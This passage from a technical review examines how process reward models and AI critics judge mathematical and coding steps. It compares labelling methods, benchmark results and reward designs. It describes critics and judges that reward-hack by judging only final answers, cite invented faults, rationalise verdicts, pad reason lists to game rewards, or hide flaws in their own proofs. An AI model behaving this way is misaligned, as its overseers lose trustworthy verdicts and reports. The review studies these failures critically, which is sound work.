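PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, contains different solutions from the Qwen team's data, so only the two middle rows isolate the effect of the labels. In those rows, Monte Carlo labels give a higher score on GSM8K's grade-school problems (74.0% against 60.9%) and a much lower one on OlympiadBench (19.4% against 39.4%). This makes sense if a completer nearly always succeeds from a valid step on an easy problem, because its success rate is then a fair guide to whether the step is correct.

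On harder problems, the scorer trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels also rejects correct solutions. It accepts only 41.3% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, though all of them reach the right answer. A critic that copied the outcome would accept them all. The scorer behaves more like a prospects critic that predicts failure on hard problems, though poor calibration on unfamiliar problems could produce the same result.

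The bottom three rows of the table rank in the opposite order on the two tests, but their best-of-eight accuracies differ by only one percentage point. Taking the majority answer among the eight gives 66.2%, better than any of these scorers. The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd data comes last on both tests, so worse error detection does not always go with better selection.

Even so, selection rewards outcome agreement. Suppose a scorer must choose between two three-step solutions to the equation. The first rejects −2 for a false reason and gives the correct answer, 3, while the second accepts −2 and answers 1. A scorer that checks each step finds one false step in each solution. It gives the steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in the first, and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 in the second. Multiplying the scores gives 0.081 and 0.162, so it picks the wrong answer. Best-of-eight would count this as a failure even though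 the scorer found both errors, and would count a scorer that judged only the answers as a success.

An outcome reward model can nearly match a step scorer on best-of-eight accuracy while being much worse at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues compared a 72-billion-parameter model trained to score whole solutions with their own step scorer of the same size. The outcome model reached 68.9% on best-of-eight and the step scorer reached 69.3%. When asked to locate first errors, the outcome model scored 38.9% and the step scorer 78.3%.

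Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Their scorer estimates, after each step, the probability that valid reasoning has broken or that broken reasoning has been repaired. When it was used to select answers, training on outcomes alone gave 74.2% accuracy, and adding human step labels gave 74.4%. This small difference is unsurprising because selection used only the last step's score. On ProcessBench, which tests error location, adding step labels raised the score from 56.2% to 65.8%. Step labels alone gave 58.3%, only slightly more than outcome labels alone. But the step labels were a fifth of PRM800K, and a language-model judge had helped filter the outcome data to reduce cases where bad reasoning led to a right answer.

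### Errors in right-answer solutions

Zhang and colleagues also report how often scorers locate the error in ProcessBench's 521 solutions with a wrong step but a right answer, which is the most direct evidence. Averaged over the four subsets, the released Math-Shepherd scorer locates 13.9% of these errors, a scorer trained on PRM800K locates 38.2%, and the Qwen team's own 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models locate 53.9% and 58.1%. These averages weight GSM8K's seven solutions as heavily as Omni-MATH's 259. Counting every solution equally gives about 14%, 33%, 56% and 66%.

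The released Math-Shepherd scorer starts from a different model than the PRM800K scorer. A fairer comparison uses a scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd data, starting from the same Qwen model as the PRM800K scorer. That scorer averages only 3.8%.

Low detection in right-answer solutions doesn't by itself show that a scorer is judging the answer, because a weak scorer may miss errors everywhere. The table therefore gives the share of first errors that the same scorers locate in wrong-answer solutions, then in right-answer ones. The wrong-answer figures are calculated by subtraction, using ProcessBench's counts and published rates.

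| Scorer | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd data | 21% / 10% | 8% / 4% | 5% / 1% |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K | 48% / 50% | 37% / 32% | 31% / 28% |
| Qwen team's 7B scorer | 68% / 68% | 58% / 48% | 55% / 56% |
| Qwen team's 72B scorer | 74% / 77% | 70% / 63% | 65% / 64% |

The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels locates errors at least twice as often when the final answer is wrong as when it is right. The answer makes little difference for a similar scorer trained on human labels. The scorer trained on human labels seems to have learned to judge steps, whereas the other learned something much closer to judging answers.

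All of ProcessBench's error-free solutions have right answers, so it also gives a false-alarm rate for the right-answer group. On Omni-MATH, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter scorer flags 17% of the error-free solutions but locates the exact first error in 56% of the flawed solutions with right answers. Judging only the answer can't explain the 56%, because guessing from position finds at most 22.5% of first errors on that subset. The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd data flags 5% of the error-free solutions and locates 1% of the errors, so there is no evidence that it checks steps on these problems. It does somewhat better on MATH, where it locates 10% of the errors and flags 3% of the error-free solutions.

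Zhang and colleagues found another sign of outcome scoring. Four released scorers (Math-Shepherd, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model and two versions of EurusPRM) gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. Zheng and colleagues report that solutions in ProcessBench average between 5.1 and 8.9 steps. If the responses in this test were of similar length, a lowest score placed at random would land on the final step about 11% to 20% of the time, at most half the observed share.

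But an accurate scorer could also give its lowest score at the end of a faulty solution if, by convention, every step after an error counts as wrong. Analyzing responses with right and wrong answers separately would help distinguish the two explanations. The Qwen team's own scorers gave their lowest score at the end much less often, so the pattern is avoidable.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drift towards outcome scoring to developers tuning their scorers for best-of-N selection, but they did not test this by changing the tuning while keeping the labels fixed. The labels alone could cause the drift, because a Monte Carlo label at the last step is the outcome itself, and EurusPRM derives its step scores from a model trained on whole-solution labels.

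Their experiment on combining step scores is less conclusive than it appears. If each score predicts eventual success, the last one already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying the scores counts the same evidence repeatedly. They report that for Monte Carlo scorers, the last score selects answers better than the product or the minimum. But in their detailed results for Math-Shepherd and two similar released scorers, selecting by the last score did 0.1 to 1.8 points worse than selecting by the product.

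### What consensus filtering improved

Zhang and colleagues kept a solution for training only if the Monte Carlo labels and a 72-billion-parameter model judge agreed on where the first error was. This consensus filtering kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. The resulting scorer was far better at locating errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Most of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from the judge, with the Monte Carlo labels reducing the amount of data needed.

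The final models used 1.5 million samples kept from an initial 3 million. The 7-billion-parameter scorer averages 73.5% on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-eight, so it also beats the majority vote.

Filtering also changed which labels worked best. Hard and soft labels based on the eight continuations performed about equally well on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better on filtered data. A soft label below 1 on a valid step trains the scorer to give correct steps lower scores. Requiring more successful continuations for a positive label made both error location and selection worse, so the lenient rule that passes a step with 3 of 8 successful continuations was the best of those tested.

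The filter probably discards most of the right-answer solutions in which the judge finds a wrong step. The original solution reached the right answer despite that step, so at least one of the eight continuations often will too, and the Monte Carlo labels will then show no error. The filter drops the solution because the labels disagree with the judge. If most such solutions are dropped, the Qwen team's scorers learned mostly from errors in wrong-answer solutions, yet they locate errors almost as well when the answer is right. For training a scorer, accurate error positions may matter more than examples of right answers reached by bad steps.

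### Less noise, but still many false alarms

Later work has tried to get better labels without a large judge or human annotators. The table compares scorers built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Training labels | Average first-error F1 | First errors located, Omni-MATH | Error-free solutions accepted, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Monte Carlo (Xie and colleagues) | 30.4% | 13% | 55% |
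| Corrected Monte Carlo (Xie and colleagues) | 57.4% | 33% | 62% |
| Corrected Monte Carlo (Ding and colleagues) | 59.1% | 38% | 53% |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5% | 30% | 86% |
| Consensus filtering (Qwen team) | 73.5% | 55% | 83% |

Scorers trained with either correction method match or slightly beat the scorer trained on PRM800K's human labels on average F1. But on Omni-MATH they reject 38% to 47% of error-free solutions, while the PRM800K scorer rejects about 14%. Cleaning the labels made the scorers much better at finding errors but did less to stop them from rejecting correct work on hard problems.

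Xie and colleagues address the recovery problem by having a small language model read each successful continuation and discount it if a later step explicitly corrects the step under examination. In the equation example, the three continuations that retest −2 would count as failures, and the false claim would get a 0. They report that this raised average F1 from 30.4% to 44.3%, although their detection and acceptance rates would give about 47%. They then trained the scorer repeatedly, replacing a label with the scorer's own prediction whenever the two differed by more than a set amount, which brought F1 to 57.4%. A wrong step that doesn't affect the answer needs no correction, so the language model's check would still let it pass.

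Ding and colleagues adjust for the difficulty of the problem. For steps close to the estimated first error, they divide the step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. A valid step with a 10% success rate gets a 1 if the completer solves only 10% of attempts at that problem, so the step is no longer unfairly penalized for the problem's difficulty. But the adjustment also raises the scores of recoverable errors. The false claim with 3 recoveries out of 8 would rise from 0.375 to 0.75 if the completer solved half its attempts at the problem.

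Their data selection also ties the step labels to the outcome. They run Monte Carlo labelling only on wrong-answer solutions, and treat every step as correct in right-answer solutions to problems the model usually solves. A right answer in the training set therefore always comes with positive labels on every step. They chose this because labelling every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations, and they found few hidden errors in the solutions they assumed were correct. Their headline gain, from 19.9% to 59.1%, is measured against the untrained model prompted to critique, not against a scorer trained on raw Monte Carlo labels.

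Class imbalance affects the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. The StepWiser experiments showed that a scorer trained mostly on positive labels accepts too many steps. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) drew 70% of their training solutions from those with both positive and negative labels, and left out extremely difficult problems where every step would score zero.

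Their main contribution is a label that needs no continuations. It measures how much a step changes the model's probability of the right answer, compared with its effect on several wrong answers:

label = log [P(right answer | step) / P(right answer)] − average of log [P(wrong answer | step) / P(wrong answer)]

If a step raises the right answer's probability from 20% to 30% and lowers one wrong answer's from 30% to 20%, the label is log 1.5 − log 0.667 ≈ 0.81 (before rescaling). Using this label cut labelling time by 84% and raised average F1 from 27.7% to 34.6%, or to 36.8% when combined with a Monte Carlo label. Using only the right-answer term gave an F1 of 15.5% and ranked wrong steps above correct ones more often than not. The wrong-answer term helps, but the label still measures movement towards the right answer, so a step that rejects −2 for a false reason would score well because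 it makes 3 more likely.

The main results in these three papers don't separate solutions with right answers from those with wrong answers. Their F1 scores therefore show that the scorers locate more errors, but not how much the improvement depends on the answer being wrong.

### Outcome training with room to reason

The strongest evidence that a scorer trained on outcome labels doesn't have to end up judging only the answer comes from a model that writes out its reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to examine another model's solution, mark its steps and judge the final outcome. As in Stepwise Think-Critique, only the judgement of the final outcome earned reward. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong raised the model's average F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3%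 to 85.2%, which is higher than prompted GPT-5.4 (79.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3%) but lower than o1-mini (87.9%).

Two methods that learn step scores from outcomes without written reasoning, starting from a closely related Qwen3 model, scored only 26.7% and 28.6% when trained on the same amount of data, and 41.5% and 45.3% when trained on 197,000 solutions. Outcome labels seem to work much better when the model can check the steps before giving a verdict. Some of the gain may also come from learning the marking format, since the untrained model did worse on grade-school problems (52.1%) than on competition problems (70.1%).

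Fan and colleagues support their method with a bound on how much the written reasoning, Z, must reveal about the correct step labels, Y. Let R be the model's internal representation before it starts to reason, o the outcome and e the error rate of its final verdicts:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(o | R) − H_b(e) − H(o | Y, R)

Here H is uncertainty in bits, and H_b(e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The bound is high when the outcome is hard to guess at first glance, the verdicts are accurate, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. However, a scorer that only copies the outcome can satisfy it. If Z is only a correct verdict, e is zero and Z reveals exactly H(o | R) − H(o | Y, R) bits about the step labels, which equals the bound. The theorem therefore guarantees information about whether the solution contains an error, but not about where the error is.

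The benchmark results are better evidence of step checking. A critic that looks for errors only when the final answer is wrong can score at most 79.4% on Omni-MATH, and this one scores 80.0%. To reach that F1, it must locate the first error in about 506 faulty solutions, even if it accepts every error-free one. Only 500 of the faulty solutions have wrong answers, so it must find at least a few errors in solutions with right answers. The margin is only 0.6 points, and separate results for faulty solutions with right and wrong answers would be much more informative.

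Fan and colleagues expect training on outcomes to help a model judge steps less when the model can guess the outcome by a shortcut, or when success depends only loosely on whether the steps are correct. Their results on software agents fit this, as the same model's accuracy at finding the first error in an agent's actions rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

An earlier comparison in Critic-CoT also suggests that written checking helps, this time for a model trained partly on critiques of its own solutions. Zheng and colleagues trained one version to give only a verdict on the whole solution, another to mark each step without explanation, and a third to examine each step in writing. They scored all three on how well they judged the whole solution.

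| Training target | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy | Wrong solutions detected, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 88.0% | 63.0% | 39.0% |
| Step marks | 89.5% | 63.8% | 35.9% |
| Written step critique | 92.3% | 72.2% | 73.7% |

Adding step marks to the verdict made almost no difference on MATH, and the model detected slightly fewer wrong solutions. Written critiques nearly doubled detection. The test measures only whether the verdicts are correct, so it can't establish whether any version flagged the right steps.

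The training data for those critiques also favours agreement with the final answer. Zheng and colleagues discard any critique that reports an error in a solution with a correct answer, because they assume the critique is probably mistaken. They checked 100 of the approving critiques they had kept for MATH solutions with correct answers, and found that 8 approved a solution that contained an error.

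## Do critics find the faults they name, or invent reasons for a verdict?

Suppose a critic reads the solution that gives 1 as the answer to √(x + 6) = x and rejects it because "squaring x gives 2x, so step 1 is wrong." The verdict is right, but the reason is false because the mistake is in step 3. A developer who checks only whether the verdict agrees with the answer key would score this critique as highly as one that found the real mistake. Stepwise Think-Critique and RL Tango base their critique rewards on this check, and Critic-CoT uses it to filter critiques of solutions with correct answers.

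A critic has the most opportunity to give false reasons when it rejects a solution. Even if the solution contains only one real mistake, the critic can wrongly object to any other step and still reach the correct verdict. An approval can also rest on a false reason, such as a claim to have checked a calculation that the critic never redid. A reward based only on the verdict allows false reasons but doesn't require them, so researchers have to check the reasons themselves to find out how often critics give false ones.

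### Rewarding a verifier for citing real faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. Mathematical experts first graded a set of model-written proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap. The model in training, called the verifier, reads a problem and a proof, summarises any faults and then gives a grade. Its first reward was

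R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |g′ − g|

Here g is the experts' grade, g′ is the verifier's grade, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

This formula doesn't include the faults the verifier cites. If a proof deserves 0 and the verifier gives it 0, the reward is 1 even if every cited fault is imaginary. A verifier that finds the fatal error but rates it as minor, and so gives the proof 0.5, gets a reward of only 0.5.

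To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second model to do the same. This meta-verifier checks whether the cited faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's grade. Its score became a third factor in the reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

A correct grade supported by imaginary faults now earns nothing, provided the meta-verifier gives the analysis a 0.

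On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed equally accurate. Checking only the grades' accuracy would have missed this improvement. Analyses were scored 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.85 means that between 15% and 30% of them fell short of full marks, and 0.96 means between 4% and 8%. Most analyses were therefore acceptable even under the first reward.

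The meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the same kind of model had supplied the training reward. Training favours any analysis that the meta-verifier accepts, even if the analysis names an imaginary fault that the meta-verifier fails to catch. To find out how much of the gain is real, experts would have to grade analyses from both versions of the verifier without knowing which version wrote each one.

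The new factor also improves flag precision more than the detection rate. An analysis that cites one fatal error and misses two others can still earn full marks, because the cited error exists and justifies a grade of 0. If the verifier cites no faults in a flawed proof, there is nothing to check, so the penalty has to come mainly from the grade.

This matters more in the later rounds of training, when Shao and colleagues stopped using expert grades. They had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the model check every reported fault several times. If majority votes confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If no analysis found a legitimate fault, the proof got a 1. Confirming a fault is easier than finding one, and they say that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses the same fault, the proof gets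 a 1, and training rewards the verifier for missing it.

### Making a proof writer report its own faults

Shao and colleagues then applied the same idea to self-critique. When they asked the model that writes proofs to assess its own work in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof Y followed by a self-analysis Z, with the reward

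R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = R_score(g′, g) × R_meta(Z)

R_Y is the verifier's grade for the proof, g, and g′ is the self-assigned grade. The table shows the reward for several cases, assuming the meta-verifier gives accurate analyses a 1 and analyses with invented faults a 0.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Self-assigned grade | Faults in the self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
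| 1 | 1 | None | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Real | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | Real | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | Invented | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 0 |

If a proof has a fatal error, the model scores 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for hiding it or inventing a different one. Repairing the proof scores much higher, so the scoring also encourages the model to look for faults before it finishes.

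The evidence that these self-analyses are valid is encouraging but indirect. On problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model made 32 separate attempts at each problem and revised each one using its own analyses. The verifier rated the proof with the highest self-assigned grade clearly above the average attempt. The self-assigned grades therefore help identify the better proofs, but a model could rank its proofs well from a general impression, without finding specific faults. Shao and colleagues also say that the model typically identified the genuine faults in its proofs on problems it did not fully solve, but they give no rate.

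### Do a judge's reasons match people's reasons?

Experts can check directly whether a fault cited in a proof is real. For tasks without a proof, the closest substitute is to compare a judge's reasons with the reasons people gave. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for judges that choose the better of two responses to a request.

They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared responses and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete reasons, and Wang and colleagues kept cases with three to seven of them. A judge then listed its own reasons in order of importance before choosing a response. Another language model scored how well each human reason matched each of the judge's reasons, from 0 to 1. Every reason could belong to only one pair, which stopped a single broad statement from matching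 several human reasons at once. The resulting measure is rationale consistency:

RC = average over cases of (total score of the best pairing ÷ number of human reasons)

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred response B for three reasons: response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. They also noted that B failed to mention playing "in advance." OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 reported three of these four points: the missing name, the broken limit and B's omission. o3-mini reported none of them and instead praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which promised fewer than 100 characters.

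The same difference appeared across the whole test. The two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise came close to Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but fell well behind it on rationale consistency. Even the best of the 19 models Wang and colleagues tested scored only about 0.4 on that measure.

The score measures the share of human reasons that the judge recovered, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the judge's reasons are invented. False extra reasons do not lower it. The score also can't always reach 1, because a judge limited to five reasons can match at most five of seven human reasons. A judge may also give a true reason that nobody wrote down. B's heading did give a length of fewer than 100 characters, but o3-mini relied on the heading without counting the characters.

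Rationale consistency also doesn't show what caused the verdict. A judge could choose B for its emoji and then list the reasons that people usually give. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment," but that term usually describes a model that behaves well in training to protect different goals. Their experiment doesn't test for hidden goals or an intention to deceive.

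### What training on verdicts did to the reasons

Wang and colleagues also trained judges with two different rewards. The first depended only on whether the judge's verdict matched the human preference, and the second multiplied that reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones. The table gives rationale consistency on the HelpSteer3 cases and on creative-writing cases that other people had annotated.

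| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 24% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 21% | 17% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 37% | 25% |

Both rewards produced nearly the same verdict accuracy during training, but they had opposite effects on the reasons. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% with the verdict-only reward and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the verdict-only model often picks the winner first and then praises it. The same change could also occur if the model still compares the responses but has stopped writing the comparison down. On creative writing, the combined reward mostly prevented a decline and produced little improvement.

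The score for reasons was average precision, which gives more credit when matching reasons come early in the list:

AP = (sum, over each matching reason, of the share of reasons up to that point that match) ÷ number of human reasons

Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match theirs. The score is (1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. If the unmatched reason came last, the score would be (1 + 1)/4 = 0.50, the same as if the judge had left it out. A judge can therefore add guesses at the end of its list without losing reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* warns that rewards that count recovered reasons encourage such padding, and recommends adding a term for precision. For a step critic, padding would mean extra false alarms.

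When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted them. A model can evidently learn to write reasons that resemble people's without using them to decide. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict requires the judge to get both right, but it could still choose the verdict first and then write reasons to fit.

Better reasons accompanied better verdicts on new material. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the combined reward raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter judge. On the mathematics part, the smaller judge improved from 78.6% to 91.1%, but the larger one stayed at 82.1%. The judges were choosing between responses supplied to them, so the results provide little evidence about how a model marks its own steps.

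### Critiques written with the answer in view

A developer can also produce critiques for training by showing the critic a correct solution. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a system called SCRIT in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. Their critic, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, often approved wrong solutions when it worked alone, so they first asked it to study a correct solution to the same problem. It then examined the solution under review step by step, stopped at the first error and wrote a correction.

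Seeing the correct solution caused a different failure. The critic sometimes approved every intermediate step and then rejected the final answer because it didn't match the reference, so it reached the right verdict without finding the error. In the equation example, it would accept the claim that both roots work, accept the sum, and then reject 1 because the reference answer is 3.

To remove these cases, Tang and colleagues kept a critique only if the same model, without the reference, judged the correction completely right. About 51% of the 665,000 critiques passed, including 92% of those on grade-school problems and 27% of those on Olympiad problems. This filter tests the correction but not the objection that led to it, so a critic could wrongly blame the factorisation in step 2, rewrite the rest of the solution correctly and still pass.

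Tang and colleagues then trained the model on 170,000 of these critiques with the reference solution removed from the input. They tested it on solutions with human-labelled errors, requiring it to identify the first wrong step and supply a valid correction. Average F1 rose from 37.8% to 45.0%, with gains of 7 to 11 points on the four ProcessBench subsets but only about one point on PRM800K. Critiques written in hindsight can therefore teach a model to locate more errors when it no longer sees the answer.

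The training improved results on the model's own solutions only slightly. The share of correct answers after critique and correction rose from 61.7% to 62.9%, compared with a rise from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately incorrect solutions. Many of the model's own answers were presumably right already, which left less room to improve. Neither comparison measures whether the critiques named real errors.

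Training on reasoning written in hindsight can also teach a model to work backwards from an answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on worked solutions written with the answer visible and with it hidden. Neither group was given the answers to the test problems, but the models trained on answer-visible solutions stated the correct answer within the first fifth of their reasoning 45% to 49% of the time, compared with about 36% for the others. They also wrote longer solutions and scored worse. These models were solving problems rather than writing critiques, but a critic trained on critiques written in hindsight could similarly learn to settle on a verdict early and then write a critique that leads to it.

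### A test with changed facts

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, ran into this problem when they trained models to predict the statute, charge and sentence in Chinese criminal cases from the facts. For the training data, a larger "teacher" model received both the facts and the court's judgment and wrote an explanation connecting them. In early experiments, the teacher often worked backwards from the judgment. Kang and colleagues then required it to reason from the facts to the statute, then the charge and finally the sentence, though its input still included the judgment.

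To test the trained models, legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the amount of a drug or the severity of an injury. They then checked whether the predicted statute, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Changed as the law requires |
|---|---|
| Before training | 43% |
| After imitating fact-first explanations | 61% |
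| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 83% |
| Same two stages, with answer-first explanations | 60% |

The last two rows differ only in the instructions to the teacher, and the 23-point gap between them is far larger than sampling error on 500 cases. The fully trained models' ordinary scores for predicting sentences were much closer, at 0.551 and 0.522 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who looked only at those scores would not have guessed how differently the two models respond to the facts.

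Kang and colleagues interpret the 83% as evidence that the written reasoning determines the prediction, but the test does not establish this because it changes the facts and observes the judgment. A model could predict a longer prison sentence directly from a larger drug quantity and write the explanation afterwards. Testing the explanation's role would require changing the written reasoning while keeping the facts the same. All the edits also should have changed the judgment, so a model that changes its judgment too readily after any edit could score well. Edits to irrelevant facts would reveal this.

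The finding is still relevant to step critiques because it suggests that the order of reasons and verdicts in training data can affect how much a model's conclusions depend on the evidence. But the percentages don't apply to them, because legal prediction doesn't involve marking a solution.

### Checking, shortcuts and rationalisation in debates

Reading critiques closely gives another kind of evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debates in which one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is right. The problems were competitive-programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. The same model played both proposer and critic, so the setup is close to self-critique, although the critic read the solution as another participant's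 work.

Claude Opus then reviewed the transcripts and looked for four kinds of behaviour:

- In verification, the judge or critic does its own work, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample.
- In a shortcut, it repeats a claim from the debate as though that were a check.
- In frame inheritance, it takes over the proposer's interpretation and checks the solution only against that.
- In rationalisation, it constructs an explanation for approving a wrong solution or rejecting a right one.

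One response can show several of these. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking. Each range covers two debate formats.

| Judge | Task | No critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 98–100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67–82% | 16–31% |
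| Qwen3-4B | Code | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Once a critic joined the debate, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking for itself, yet its verdicts stayed about as accurate. The same problem appeared in the proof-grading and preference studies, where verdicts were equally accurate despite large differences in the work behind them.

Wrong verdicts had different causes. When judges approved an incorrect puzzle solution, 89% to 100% of the transcripts showed frame inheritance. When the two weakest judges approved incorrect code, 92% to 100% showed shortcuts. When judges rejected a correct solution, 67% to 100% showed rationalisation.

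The label behind that last range is broader than post-hoc rationalisation, in which the judge reaches a verdict first and then finds reasons for it. By definition, only a wrong verdict can count as rationalisation, and the reviewer's instructions depended on whether the verdict was right. A judge that derives a slightly wrong rule and therefore rejects a right solution would get that label, even though its reasoning produced the verdict. A transcript alone can't confirm that the verdict came first. No human checked the reviewer's labels, and Elasky and colleagues advise readers to rely more on large differences between conditions than on the exact rates.

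### How often do critics object to sound work?

The rates of false objections in these debates are more reliable, because hidden tests or an exact target grid show whether each solution is correct. Critics rejected a correct solution in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of programming debates.

Those figures are shares of all debates. The published counts also give the share of rejections that were mistaken, where the solution was correct and the critic's argument against it must have been wrong. On puzzles, 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejections and 8% of Opus 4.6's were mistaken. On code, the share was 15% for Qwen3.5-122B, 17% for gpt-oss-120B and 33% for Qwen3.5-35B.

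These are minimum rates for false reasons, since a critic can also reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. One program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic correctly identified that input as the problem but claimed that the program would print 0. The judge then approved the program with 99% confidence because of a table that listed a special case for 0, which the code did not contain.

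Elasky and colleagues say the rate is higher on code because a false trace is easily mistaken for a real one. In one debate, a critic simulated a correct program but left out a line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. In another, a judge overruled both participants because of a supposed indexing bug that the preceding line of code prevented. A false rule for a puzzle is harder to defend because it has to fit several worked examples.

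Mathematical steps probably fall between these cases. A reader can often check an algebraic claim by substituting a number, but a false objection to a long argument can be as hard to detect as a false program trace. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments because a right final answer can hide weak reasoning. In one of their pilot debates, the proposer correctly answered an inequality problem, and the critic accepted the key claim, that a particular sequence gives the maximum, without proving it. A grader using only the answer key would have marked the critic's approval as correct.

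Some critiques in the same debates found real faults. In a problem about building trees, the proposer's code accepted any required sum of at least n. The critic argued that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge rederived this bound and tried n = 3 with a required sum of 3, and the code produced a tree with a sum of 5. Before seeing the critique, the same judge had approved the code after tracing the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case. A specific, testable objection like this one is a better sign of a real fault than a general complaint about the code.

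### What happens when the critic's information changes?

In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges could inspect a database to check another agent's work. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved to the new system. The judge that had also seen a false note from a supposed expert reviewer scored the job 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. Since both judges found the same evidence, the note must account for the different verdicts. This example shows that a critic can carry out a real check and then ignore the result.

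A critic's stated reasons may all be true of the response and still leave out a cause of the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports an experiment that swapped labels dating two responses to 1950 and 2025. On a creative-writing test, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%, in favour of the response labelled as newer. The explanations did not mention the dates. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes the same pattern for labels that attribute a response to an expert, a person or a language model.

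The final answer could act as such a cue for a critic of mathematical steps. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this among judge biases as "fallacy oversight," the tendency to ignore logical errors in the steps and attend only to the final result. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments on other models' solutions. When Taşaltı and colleagues replaced the final answers, their judges accepted fewer solutions, but the judges did not mark individual steps, so the experiment cannot show whether they also faulted sound steps. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed the correct answer, their critics improved only on solutions with wrong answers, which suggests that they checked more closely when a solution's answer did not match.

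People show a related pattern, although its cause is less clear. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 participants each read one explanation of a moral judgement about an image, and most of the explanations contained a planted error. Participants who agreed more with the judgement were less likely to report an error (r = −0.29). Those who missed a planted error rated their agreement at 4.08 out of 7 on average, close to the 4.21 for explanations without errors, while those who reported one averaged 3.30. Agreement may have made people less careful, but noticing an error may also have reduced their agreement, and participants answered the question about errors before rating their agreement. Half of the explanations supported the benchmark's verdict and half supported the opposite verdict, but the main analysis averages over both groups.

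None of these experiments tests self-critique, because none has a model mark the steps of its own solution with its final answer hidden or replaced. The closest case is the proof writer in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, but its self-analysis always follows the complete proof, so the results cannot show whether the model found a fault first or looked for one only after deciding that the proof had failed.

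## Is a model a worse judge of its own steps than of another's?

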